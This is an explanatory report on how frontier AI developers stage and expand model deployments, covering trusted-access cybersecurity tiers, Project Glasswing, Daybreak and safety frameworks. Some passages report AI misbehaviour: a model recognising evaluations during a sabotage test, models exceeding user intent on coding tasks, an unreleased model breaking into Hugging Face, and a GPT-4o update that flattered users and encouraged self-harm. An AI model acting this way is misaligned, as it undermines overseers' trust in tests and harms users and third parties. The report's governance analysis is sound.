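# Who decides when a frontier AI model's deployment expands, and on what criteria

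## What is decided when a deployment expands?

OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to the general public on 9 July 2026, after about two weeks in which only a small group of partners could use them (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). The developer of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, can widen access in stages, and each expansion requires its own decision.

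In this case, somebody had to judge whether GPT-5.6 was safe enough for wider release. The leading developers make such judgements under a safety framework, a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding on release. Frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, below the top level, "Critical". Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, running a classifier (an automatic filter that looks for forbidden content) and monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns. Jailbreaks are inputs that make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search for jailbreaks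 that work across many requests.

No search for jailbreaks finds all of them. A missed jailbreak would probably matter little among about 20 partners, the number Constantin (2026) gives in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, but it could matter a great deal among the public. A decision to widen access therefore needs its own justification, because safeguards that are good enough for one group can be too weak for another.

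Staged release goes back to GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in four sizes between February and November 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how OpenAI used the time between releases to study risks and benefits. At the final release, OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. In 2019 "staged release" meant publishing a weaker model before a stronger one. According to *Staged release*, a post on the idea's history and merits, the term now covers almost any limited first release, whether of a weaker version, to a few users, or with some functions switched off.

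### Stages and the ways to expand

A stage is a level of access to a model, set by who may use it, for what, and with which safeguards. An expansion is a move to a stage with more users, more permitted uses, more autonomy or fewer safeguards. A step-back is a return to a narrower stage after an expansion.

Expansions that add users are the kind that make the news. On 9 July, OpenAI moved GPT-5.6 to general availability, the stage at which any paying or registered customer can use a model. Expansion can continue after that: on 6 August, the company gave people on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans a new default model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for updated versions. A developer can also expand by country. Two days before the public launch, OpenAI announced that it was "expanding preview access globally", as 9to5Mac reported.

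A deployment can also expand without adding users, when the developer permits riskier uses to people who already have the model. Even after GPT-5.6's public launch, OpenAI kept its most sensitive cybersecurity and biological abilities for trusted defenders. This is an example of trusted access, a stage open only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Opening those abilities to every customer would be a large expansion, even with no change in the number of accounts. Letting a model do more without asking is also an expansion. A model that operates a computer can stop and ask its user to confirm a risky action, and OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models adjust the rule for when it asks. A looser rule lets the model do more on its own. This matters somewhat more for GPT-5.6 than for its predecessor, because OpenAI's tests of coding tasks found it more likely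 to go beyond what the user intended, though still at low rates.

A deployment also expands when a company removes safeguards, which is easy to miss because the company may not announce it. OpenAI's cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. They also interfere with harmless work, and the company intends to reduce that interference as it learns. Some of the reduction will presumably come from more accurate filters that catch the same attacks but block fewer innocent requests. Some may come from loosening the safeguards. Only loosening is an expansion, but it is hard for people outside the company to tell which of the two has happened.

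The last way to expand is to let people download the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and run it on their own machines. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged access in six levels, from fully closed through staged, hosted and cloud-based access to downloadable and fully open. The gradient shows how much control a developer has given up, but it is too coarse for most expansion decisions. For example, GPT-5.6 went from about 20 organisations to the whole public without moving any closer to being downloadable.

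Upgrading the model itself is a borderline case of expansion, because the same people have access but can do more with the model. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), from Partnership on AI, a body that draws on industry, academia and civil society, recommends a renewed governance process when an update significantly expands what a model can do. That seems right, because a developer could otherwise win approval for a modest model and then replace it with a more capable one.

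### What a developer can take back

As long as the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can reverse most of these moves by closing accounts, withdrawing a permitted use, tightening the confirmation rule or restoring a filter. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected customers on a hosted service because the developer can then update or shut down every running copy with minimal disruption.

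A developer cannot withdraw a model from use once people have downloaded its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have taken down its own copy, but every other copy would have kept working.

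A developer that releases a model's weights loses more than the ability to recall it. Anyone who holds the weights can switch off a filter that runs alongside the model. Refusals trained into the model are only slightly harder to remove. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), research has shown that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can undo even techniques designed to resist tampering, with fewer than 100 examples. The developer also no longer sees what people do with the model, so it may never learn that scaling back the deployment would have been a good idea.

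This worry is greater because downloadable models are not far behind closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of hands-on biological knowledge relevant to weapons risk.

A developer can take the sensible precaution of running a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues point out that such a developer would probably let customers fine-tune the hosted model on any data they liked, because the purpose is to see what people will do once nobody can stop them. They also discuss intermediate options, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's own servers, though attackers may be able to reconstruct that part, or publishing the model in encrypted form, which is practical today only for models far smaller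 than any frontier system. Few developers report taking any of these steps. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025 and found no mention of staged deployment, though some developers may have staged deployment without documenting it.

Even on a hosted service, an expansion can be only partly reversed. Restoring the old GPT-4o ended users' exposure to the new version but did not help anyone it had already harmed. If an attacker uses a model to find a flaw in widely used software, the attacker still knows about the flaw after losing access to the model. Reversing an expansion prevents further harm of the same kind, so its value depends on how soon someone notices the problem.

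### Expanding too early and holding too long

A decision to expand can come too early, and a decision to hold can last too long. Different people pay for each.

When access widens too early, much of the harm falls on people who have no dealings with the developer. OpenAI's threat model for cyber attacks focuses on three catastrophes: a break-in to industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. Few of the victims would have agreed to take the risk. Users can be harmed too, as the GPT-4o episode showed. The developer may lose its reputation and perhaps some lawsuits, but that would probably be only part of the damage.

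Delaying expansion too long harms would-be users first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected that a restricted preview keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying so, but the point about defenders has some force. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and the company expects defenders' advantage to narrow as models improve. If that is correct, a month of delay leaves defenders less time to use it. The developer also loses sales and market position. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) compared the launch with that of Fable 5, which the rival developer Anthropic had put back on the market only days before.

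So a developer bears nearly all of its own losses from waiting but only part of the harm from haste. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model the consequences formally in *Technology Speed Limits*. In each period, a firm chooses how widely to deploy a technology that may be good or bad for society. It learns by scaling up, which risks spreading something dangerous, and by waiting, which delays the gains. If society's payoff is *v*, the firm's is *g*(*v*), where *g* is increasing and convex with *g*(0) = 0. This means that, relative to society, the firm gains disproportionately when things go well or suffers less when they go badly, which inclines it towards more risk.

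Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the policy with the best worst-case guarantee is an adaptive speed limit, which caps deployment in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The firm can choose any level of deployment up to the cap, and nobody has to push it to go faster. If a firm that is keener than society to deploy still holds back, it does so because waiting may reveal bad news in time to act on it, and society benefits from that caution too.

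Two of the model's assumptions limit how far this carries over. The first is that deployment can never shrink, which fits released weights well but hosted models badly. The case for a tight cap is weaker if deployment can be scaled back. The second is that the regulator wants exactly what society wants. A real regulator may well be biased towards delay, because it loses no sales by waiting and people seldom blame it for a software flaw that an AI model would have found.

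### How an expansion differs from a first release

Before anyone outside the company has used a model, the evidence consists of tests and forecasts. To forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with the older GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and counted the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. The company predicted, among other things, that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. Because people wrote their side of those conversations to an older model, the method cannot show what they would attempt with a stronger one.

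A model may recognise that it is being tested, and its good behaviour is then weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed case in its unprompted test, but the model showed awareness of being evaluated in 3.2% of those runs and in 9% of runs in a companion test.

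By the time of an expansion, real use has begun to supply the missing evidence. Some requests have triggered the filters, and testers may have reported jailbreaks. OpenAI wanted its preview to show whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still finish normal work. Misuse that gets through is a reason to delay expansion, while blocked legitimate work shows how caution burdens users. But this evidence comes from people who already have access. Vetted partners have little reason to attack the model, and the next stage will admit people who do.

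How much staging adds depends on how good the developer's other precautions are. *Staged release* is rather sceptical, arguing that a narrow first stage seems superfluous if a developer draws out a model's dangerous abilities in testing, leaves a margin for error, guards against jailbreaks and monitors use. But it also says that probably no company was doing all of this very well, and that staging would probably matter more once fairly small advances could make catastrophic misuse possible. OpenAI now treats its models as "High" in two areas of severe risk, so the sceptical case looks weaker than it did.

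A decision about expansion also has more possible outcomes than a decision about first release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a cycle in existing risk management standards, in which the developer assesses the risk, adds measures to reduce it, and assesses it again. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer can add further measures, halt the deployment or recall the model. Recall is possible only after a first release, so whoever rejects an expansion may also have to choose between keeping the current deployment and rolling it back.

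### The four parts of the decision

Any decision about expanding a deployment has a decider, evidence, criteria and a default. These can vary independently. A government might apply criteria that a developer wrote, or an independent body might rule on evidence that only the developer can collect.

Under an earlier version of Anthropic's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model. They used a report on the model's capabilities, with comments from inside and outside the company. They had to share their decision with the board and a separate trust before going ahead. Anthropic could deploy a model only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place. The two decision-makers had considerable room to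 judge what counted as "sufficiently", and their company stood to gain from a launch.

It is not always clear who decides. OpenAI's system card presents the public release of GPT-5.6 as the company's own decision, made after a recommendation from its internal Safety Advisory Group. Stan describes a release that followed US government approval.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the default determines whether a deployment expands. Anthropic's rule was a default-hold, which keeps a deployment at its current stage unless someone shows that expansion is acceptable. Under a default-expansion, the deployment expands unless someone shows reason to stop it. Suppose that 20 vetted partners use a model for a month and report two minor jailbreaks. The safeguards may be strong, or the partners may hardly have tested them. A default-hold would keep the model with those partners until someone finds out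 which is true, while a default-expansion would release it to the public on the planned date.

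## What stages lie between testing and general release?

Anthropic's most capable models have taken a longer, less direct route to the public than GPT-5.6 did. The company first chose the users itself, then sold a heavily guarded version to everyone. Later it let some customers receive the model's results but not prompt it, and after that it took applications for the less guarded version.

### From chosen partners to open applications

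Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Eleven outside organisations, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, joined the project at its launch. Anthropic also let in more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Members could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws and to run simulated attacks on their systems.

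Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally. Before offering models of that class to everyone, it wanted safeguards that would detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test those safeguards first on a less capable model.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives two conditions for admission: a successful attack on the member's code could be catastrophic, and the member must meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most members, "catastrophic" meant that an attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly had access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Partner lists at Anthropic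 and OpenAI later needed US government approval, according to a CNBC report relayed in Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

In the June announcement, Anthropic also said that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough for general release. A week later it launched Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for the public. The statement and the launch may be consistent, because Fable 5 blocked security work that could serve either attack or defence, which is easier than telling attackers from defenders. But Anthropic had published no measure of "robust enough", so outsiders could not tell whether it had met its condition or relaxed it.

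A stage introduced in August gives customers the model's results but does not let them talk to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes this arrangement in Claude Security, a scanning product. A customer selects some code, Mythos 5 scans it, and the customer receives a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask for an attack. A list of flaws would still be useful to an attacker, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own.

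### What an applicant goes through

Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for access to Mythos-class models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of trusted access. Defense Access covers tasks such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and the building of attack tools. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as those for power grids and transfers between banks, and existing Glasswing members move into it. An organisation's administrator files one application and names a tier. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access.

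Anthropic then verifies the applicant's identity. A person needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access also requires a track record, because these checks don't show whether the applicant is competent. An established testing firm can offer an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

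The applicant also declares a purpose. Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems and independent bug bounty work. The organisation needs separate approval for each service it provides to clients, and the clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access, where it reviews each applicant with the US government.

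An approved organisation can give Red Team Access to at most 75 people and Specialized Access to at most 25. In both tiers, it must give its word that it runs background checks on staff, uses company-controlled devices and has logins that resist phishing (tricking someone into giving up a password). Anthropic enforces some other rules by technical means. For example, if an organisation exceeds its seat limit in Anthropic's developer console, every workspace there loses the special access until the number falls.

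Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the default period as 30 days. Some organisations are exempt and can use the programme with no data retention. An earlier application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded such organisations. If an exempt organisation misuses its access, Anthropic has less data with which to detect it.

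The programme's rules set no expiry date for approval, but new security requirements partly serve as a renewal check. From 15 December 2026, for example, Defense Access requires phishing-resistant logins and no longer allows long-lived access keys, so members who do not adapt will fall out of compliance. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides on the new application.

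### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI launched a pilot for both individuals and institutions in February 2026 because its safeguards were getting in the way of honest work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from the code's owner or from someone planning a break-in. People who verified their identity would meet fewer refusals, and teams that needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only level. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that the identity check used a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed.

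In April, OpenAI said it was expanding access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse less, for a limited group of vetted security firms and researchers. In May it previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) said access would probably broaden as identity checks, limits on approved use and monitoring for misuse improved. Like Anthropic's condition, it did not specify how much improvement was needed.

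The May post also showed what each level allowed. When OpenAI asked for a working attack on a publicly known flaw, to be used in a test environment, the standard GPT-5.5 refused and the version for verified defenders complied. When OpenAI then asked for the attack to be run against a live website, the verified defenders' version refused and GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool.

The programme is now called Daybreak and has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and gives them the general models with fewer refusals. Daybreak Red adds the specially trained cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version went along with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed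 95.0%. Blue makes little difference here because it removes the filters around the model but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into it. Blue should help much more with everyday defensive work, which seldom triggers those refusals.

An organisation that wants Daybreak fills in an intake form, and Persona then verifies the business. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI next runs its own suitability checks and states which tier and models it has approved. Even then, the standard safeguards stay in place until an administrator switches Daybreak on for particular people or projects. This seems sensible, since staff who are not doing security work keep the standard safeguards.

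Google has also used a limited stage. Only selected users could try Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it first on its index. A company may also restrict early access to save computing power or collect feedback, so a limited stage does not by itself show that the developer considers its model dangerous. Outsiders can tell why access is limited only if the developer publishes its rules for admitting users and a condition for ending the stage. A cybersecurity score might have offered a clue, but Anthropic's comparison of leading models has none for Carbon, though it lists the model's results in coding and office work.

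### Promoting a user and promoting a model

Access can widen when a user moves up a tier or when the developer opens a model to a whole tier. OpenAI's programme treats these separately. The table shows the safeguards that OpenAI says applied in November 2026.

| Model | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
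| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Moving a firm from Blue to Red changes only that firm's access, so OpenAI needs evidence about the firm's identity, security and reasons for asking. Expanding a tier's access to a model affects every firm in the tier. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that OpenAI says it is working on reducing refusals for Blue users of Astra, a model it delayed in the summer after testing showed critical hacking abilities. Knowing that one firm is honest would not settle whether this is wise, because OpenAI needs to know what Astra can do with fewer refusals and what would happen if the least careful member of the tier had it.

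Either kind of promotion can be hard to see. Anthropic's Defense Access has no default limit on users, and the company thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If Anthropic approves them one at a time, a trusted-access stage could approach general availability without anyone deciding to expand it. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* describes a product name that points to a flagship model, by default GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI points the name at a stronger model, approved users could get the upgrade without a new check. A cap on the number of users, or a new review each time the number reaches a set level, would address the first problem. A rule that approval covers only named models would address the second, and OpenAI already has such a rule for GPT-6 Cyber.

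### One model in two forms

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, for which Anthropic relaxes those safeguards. Fable 5.1, from the previous pair, declined high-risk requests or passed them to a less capable Opus model, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide.

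For most purposes, the public loses little from Fable 5.2's safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Safeguards are also relaxed only for a specific field. A security team in the Cyber Verification Program is still subject to the full biology safeguards, and biologists apply through a separate programme.

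This design makes the decision about general release much easier, because a developer can release a useful model without giving everyone its most dangerous abilities. However, the public then has access to a system that contains those abilities, and only the safeguards prevent their use. If someone finds a jailbreak for Fable that works across many requests, the vetting for Mythos no longer protects much. Under Project Glasswing in April, an outsider would have needed an account as well as a jailbreak.

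Much of the dangerous ability in OpenAI's separate cyber models is in its public model too, so the separation is a weaker barrier than it looks. OpenAI said it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend a significant gain in ability. GPT-5.6-Cyber was trained in skills such as developing attacks, but the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did best on one hard test of attack-building within the standard limit on steps.

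### A scheme for sorting systems into tiers

The companies designed these tiers for their own products. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a common scheme that regulators would run. Tier 1, AI for Learning, contains deliberately limited systems that anyone may use anonymously or download. Tier 2, AI for Exploration, serves research and development, with checks on identity and use that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3, Full-Scale Frontier AI, is open only to vetted organisations, and nobody may publish the weights.

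Four things determine a system's tier: its capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the stakes of the field where people use it (*D*), and an indicator of declared use and demonstrated safety (*S*). Each points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the strictest wins:

*T* = max{*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>}

A developer cannot get a dangerous model into Tier 1 by calling it educational, and a low score on one measure cannot offset a high score on another.

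Toh and Jain also have a rule for missing evidence. Until the developer shows that a system meets its tier's safety requirements, the system either gets the narrowest access that the tier allows or moves provisionally into the next, stricter tier. For example, if the developer of a Tier 2 model has not tested whether the model's safeguards survive further training, the regulating body could limit access to identified and monitored users or temporarily treat the model as a Tier 3 system. This form of default-hold gives the developer a reason to run the test.

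The rule is weakest for Tier 3 systems, because they have no higher tier to move to and missing evidence can only narrow their access within Tier 3. The scheme does set a capability ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system, but that ceiling does not address what remains unknown about a model.

Taking the strictest score also creates a problem, because good safeguards can widen access within a tier but cannot lower the tier. If the model behind Fable and Mythos belongs in Tier 3 for its capability, then on a plain reading Fable does too, however well its safeguards work, and the public could not have it. The autonomy measure pushes any system towards Tier 3 if it works for long periods with delegated authority over outside actions, as many coding agents already on general sale probably do. Toh and Jain's scheme would thus be much stricter than current practice, and whether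 that is a fault depends on how far one trusts safeguards to hold.

### What a head start is worth

The main argument for releasing a model in tiers is that defenders can fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. The argument is strong if defenders really get a head start and use it. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. By June, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mythos Preview's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw, since patched, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

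But Anthropic says that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws the models find. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws in the kernel (the core) of a single operating system, each of which could let an attacker gain extra privileges. Somebody has to check and fix each one, and users then have to install the fixes. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of what a restricted stage has achieved, and the number of fixes in use would be better. Using that measure would favour giving early access to people who maintain software over those who only test it.

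Tiers also fail if the wrong people get in. An attacker who steals a vetted member's login, or a colleague who shares the member's account, can use the tool without being vetted. Both companies have responded with stricter account security. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, a small device that a thief cannot copy by phishing. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts programmatic requests by default only from approved network addresses. These measures make theft harder but do little to stop an approved employee who turns to crime, so monitoring is the main protection against that. OpenAI also widened access before the key requirement took full effect. It started its pilot in February but gave existing individual users until 1 October to comply.

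### Who is left out, and for how long

Selective access gives AI companies a say in which security firms prosper, as the title of Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says. Small firms and independent researchers have the most to lose. A lone tester cannot get Red Team Access from Anthropic or apply for Daybreak Red, however good their record. Someone who starts a two-person firm may have to wait a year until its business registration is old enough to qualify.

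OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues against this sort of gatekeeping. It promises clear, objective criteria and says that it is neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. OpenAI's current rules fall somewhat short of that, because they also weigh an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is a matter of judgement and probably favours large firms.

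People can benefit from a restricted model without using it. When the maintainers of a widely used program fix a flaw, every hospital and small business that installs the update is safer. This is a good reason to admit maintainers first, but doing so does not help an organisation with its own software, or a researcher whose living depends on finding flaws. Products that deliver a model's results without direct access to it fill some of this gap. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits, but a subsidy does not help those who fail the admission test.

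*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers but raises questions of accountability: who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what those denied access can do about it. Anthropic's detailed admission rules now answer much of the question about criteria, but users still have little recourse. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user described losing approved access after a day with no explanation, and another reported the same problem. Two complaints don't show how common this is, but a security team that relies on the tool needs a reason for losing access and a quick way to correct mistakes. It would take a company little effort to provide a written reason and a review by someone who did not make the first decision.

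Tiers may also outlive their purpose. Anthropic has widened access repeatedly, and OpenAI now gives Blue users fewer refusals on several general models. But a company that sells a guarded version to the public and a freer one to approved customers can keep doing so indefinitely. Some abilities may never be safe to offer to everyone, and for those a permanent tier is right. The case for a tier meant to give defenders a head start, however, weakens as attackers get comparable tools and defenders finish their repairs. A developer could set an end date for such a tier and commit to publishing new reasons for any extension.

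## How do developers decide today?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, executives decide whether to release a model, on advice from their own staff. The companies' safety frameworks describe this process in some detail for new models, but contain far fewer rules about admitting more users or loosening a safeguard later.

### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, centres on Risk Reports. In each report, the company describes what its models could do, how its safeguards work and whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's specialists draft the report, colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods, and outside experts usually comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and make the final decision on any deployment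 that follows from it.

Under the older procedure, the same two people had to inform the board and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Now they must inform both "promptly" after approving a report, and they don't have to wait for a reply. The board may therefore learn of a release only afterwards, when it can ask for a step-back but no longer for a delay.

The board and the trust have gained power in one kind of case. Anthropic may want to argue that a release is acceptable because it adds little to the dangers that other companies' models already pose. If this argument about marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, both bodies must approve the report. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so judges whether the role is major. An officer who wanted to avoid the extra approvals could call the role minor, though the board and trust would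 see the report afterwards and could object.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no rule on widening access to a model. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release. In between, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Giving the same model to more people requires neither document, so adding 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, as Anthropic did in June, would not by itself require a new assessment. The Responsible Scaling Officer does check major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy, and this check may catch some expansions.

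Anthropic has some rules on removing safeguards. It promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as they are now. More generally, it must either keep to the safeguards described in its last Risk Report or disclose noteworthy changes, usually in the next one. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. So Anthropic could loosen a filter against cyber attacks and tell the public some months later.

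None of the policy's four capability thresholds covers cyber attacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. The omission is odd, given that Anthropic restricted Mythos, its best-known staged release, because of what the model could do in cybersecurity. The company can assess dangers that are not on the list, and evidently did so here.

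An older version of Anthropic's policy came closer to regulating expansion. From October 2024, a model that needed the company's stronger deployment safeguards had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards, before general access. Access controls and monitoring were enough for sufficiently trusted users, so moving a model from them to the public meant passing a harder test. The 2026 policy has no equivalent step.

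At least 200 Anthropic employees see each Risk Report without redactions. Any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. None of this gives an employee or the reviewer a veto over a release.

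### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, staff prepare one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reviews both. It then assesses the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. The company publishes its findings with each frontier release.

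The framework covers first releases, but it also applies when OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys an existing model, for example by letting customers fine-tune it or by publishing its weights, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. A large enough loosening of safeguards would presumably count too. The examples don't include admitting more users, and someone at OpenAI has to judge whether the earlier reports still apply. In practice, OpenAI got a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group before it opened GPT-5.6 to the public.

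OpenAI considers these rules out of date. On 18 August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes two developments that had raised the company's concern. During testing, an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

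OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under EU and Californian rules. A separate document, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets out OpenAI's own approach to severe risks, including where its practices go further than the law. OpenAI can therefore rewrite much of its internal procedure without any change in the law.

Who now writes OpenAI's assessments is also disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An advisory group depends on the people who prepare its evidence, so a weaker team could mean weaker advice even if the written procedure stayed the same.

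The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows a model that has reached a capability threshold to become generally available only after an internal governance body finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Any limited release before that point is in effect a hold point, a stage the model may not leave until a named party has agreed or someone has reviewed named evidence. A September 2025 revision extended such reviews to some large-scale uses inside the company.

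The table compares the three procedures, with the date of each version.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | In-house specialists | In-house teams | In-house teams |
| Who reviews it | Colleagues, usually also outside experts | Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance body |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Company leadership | Internal governance body |
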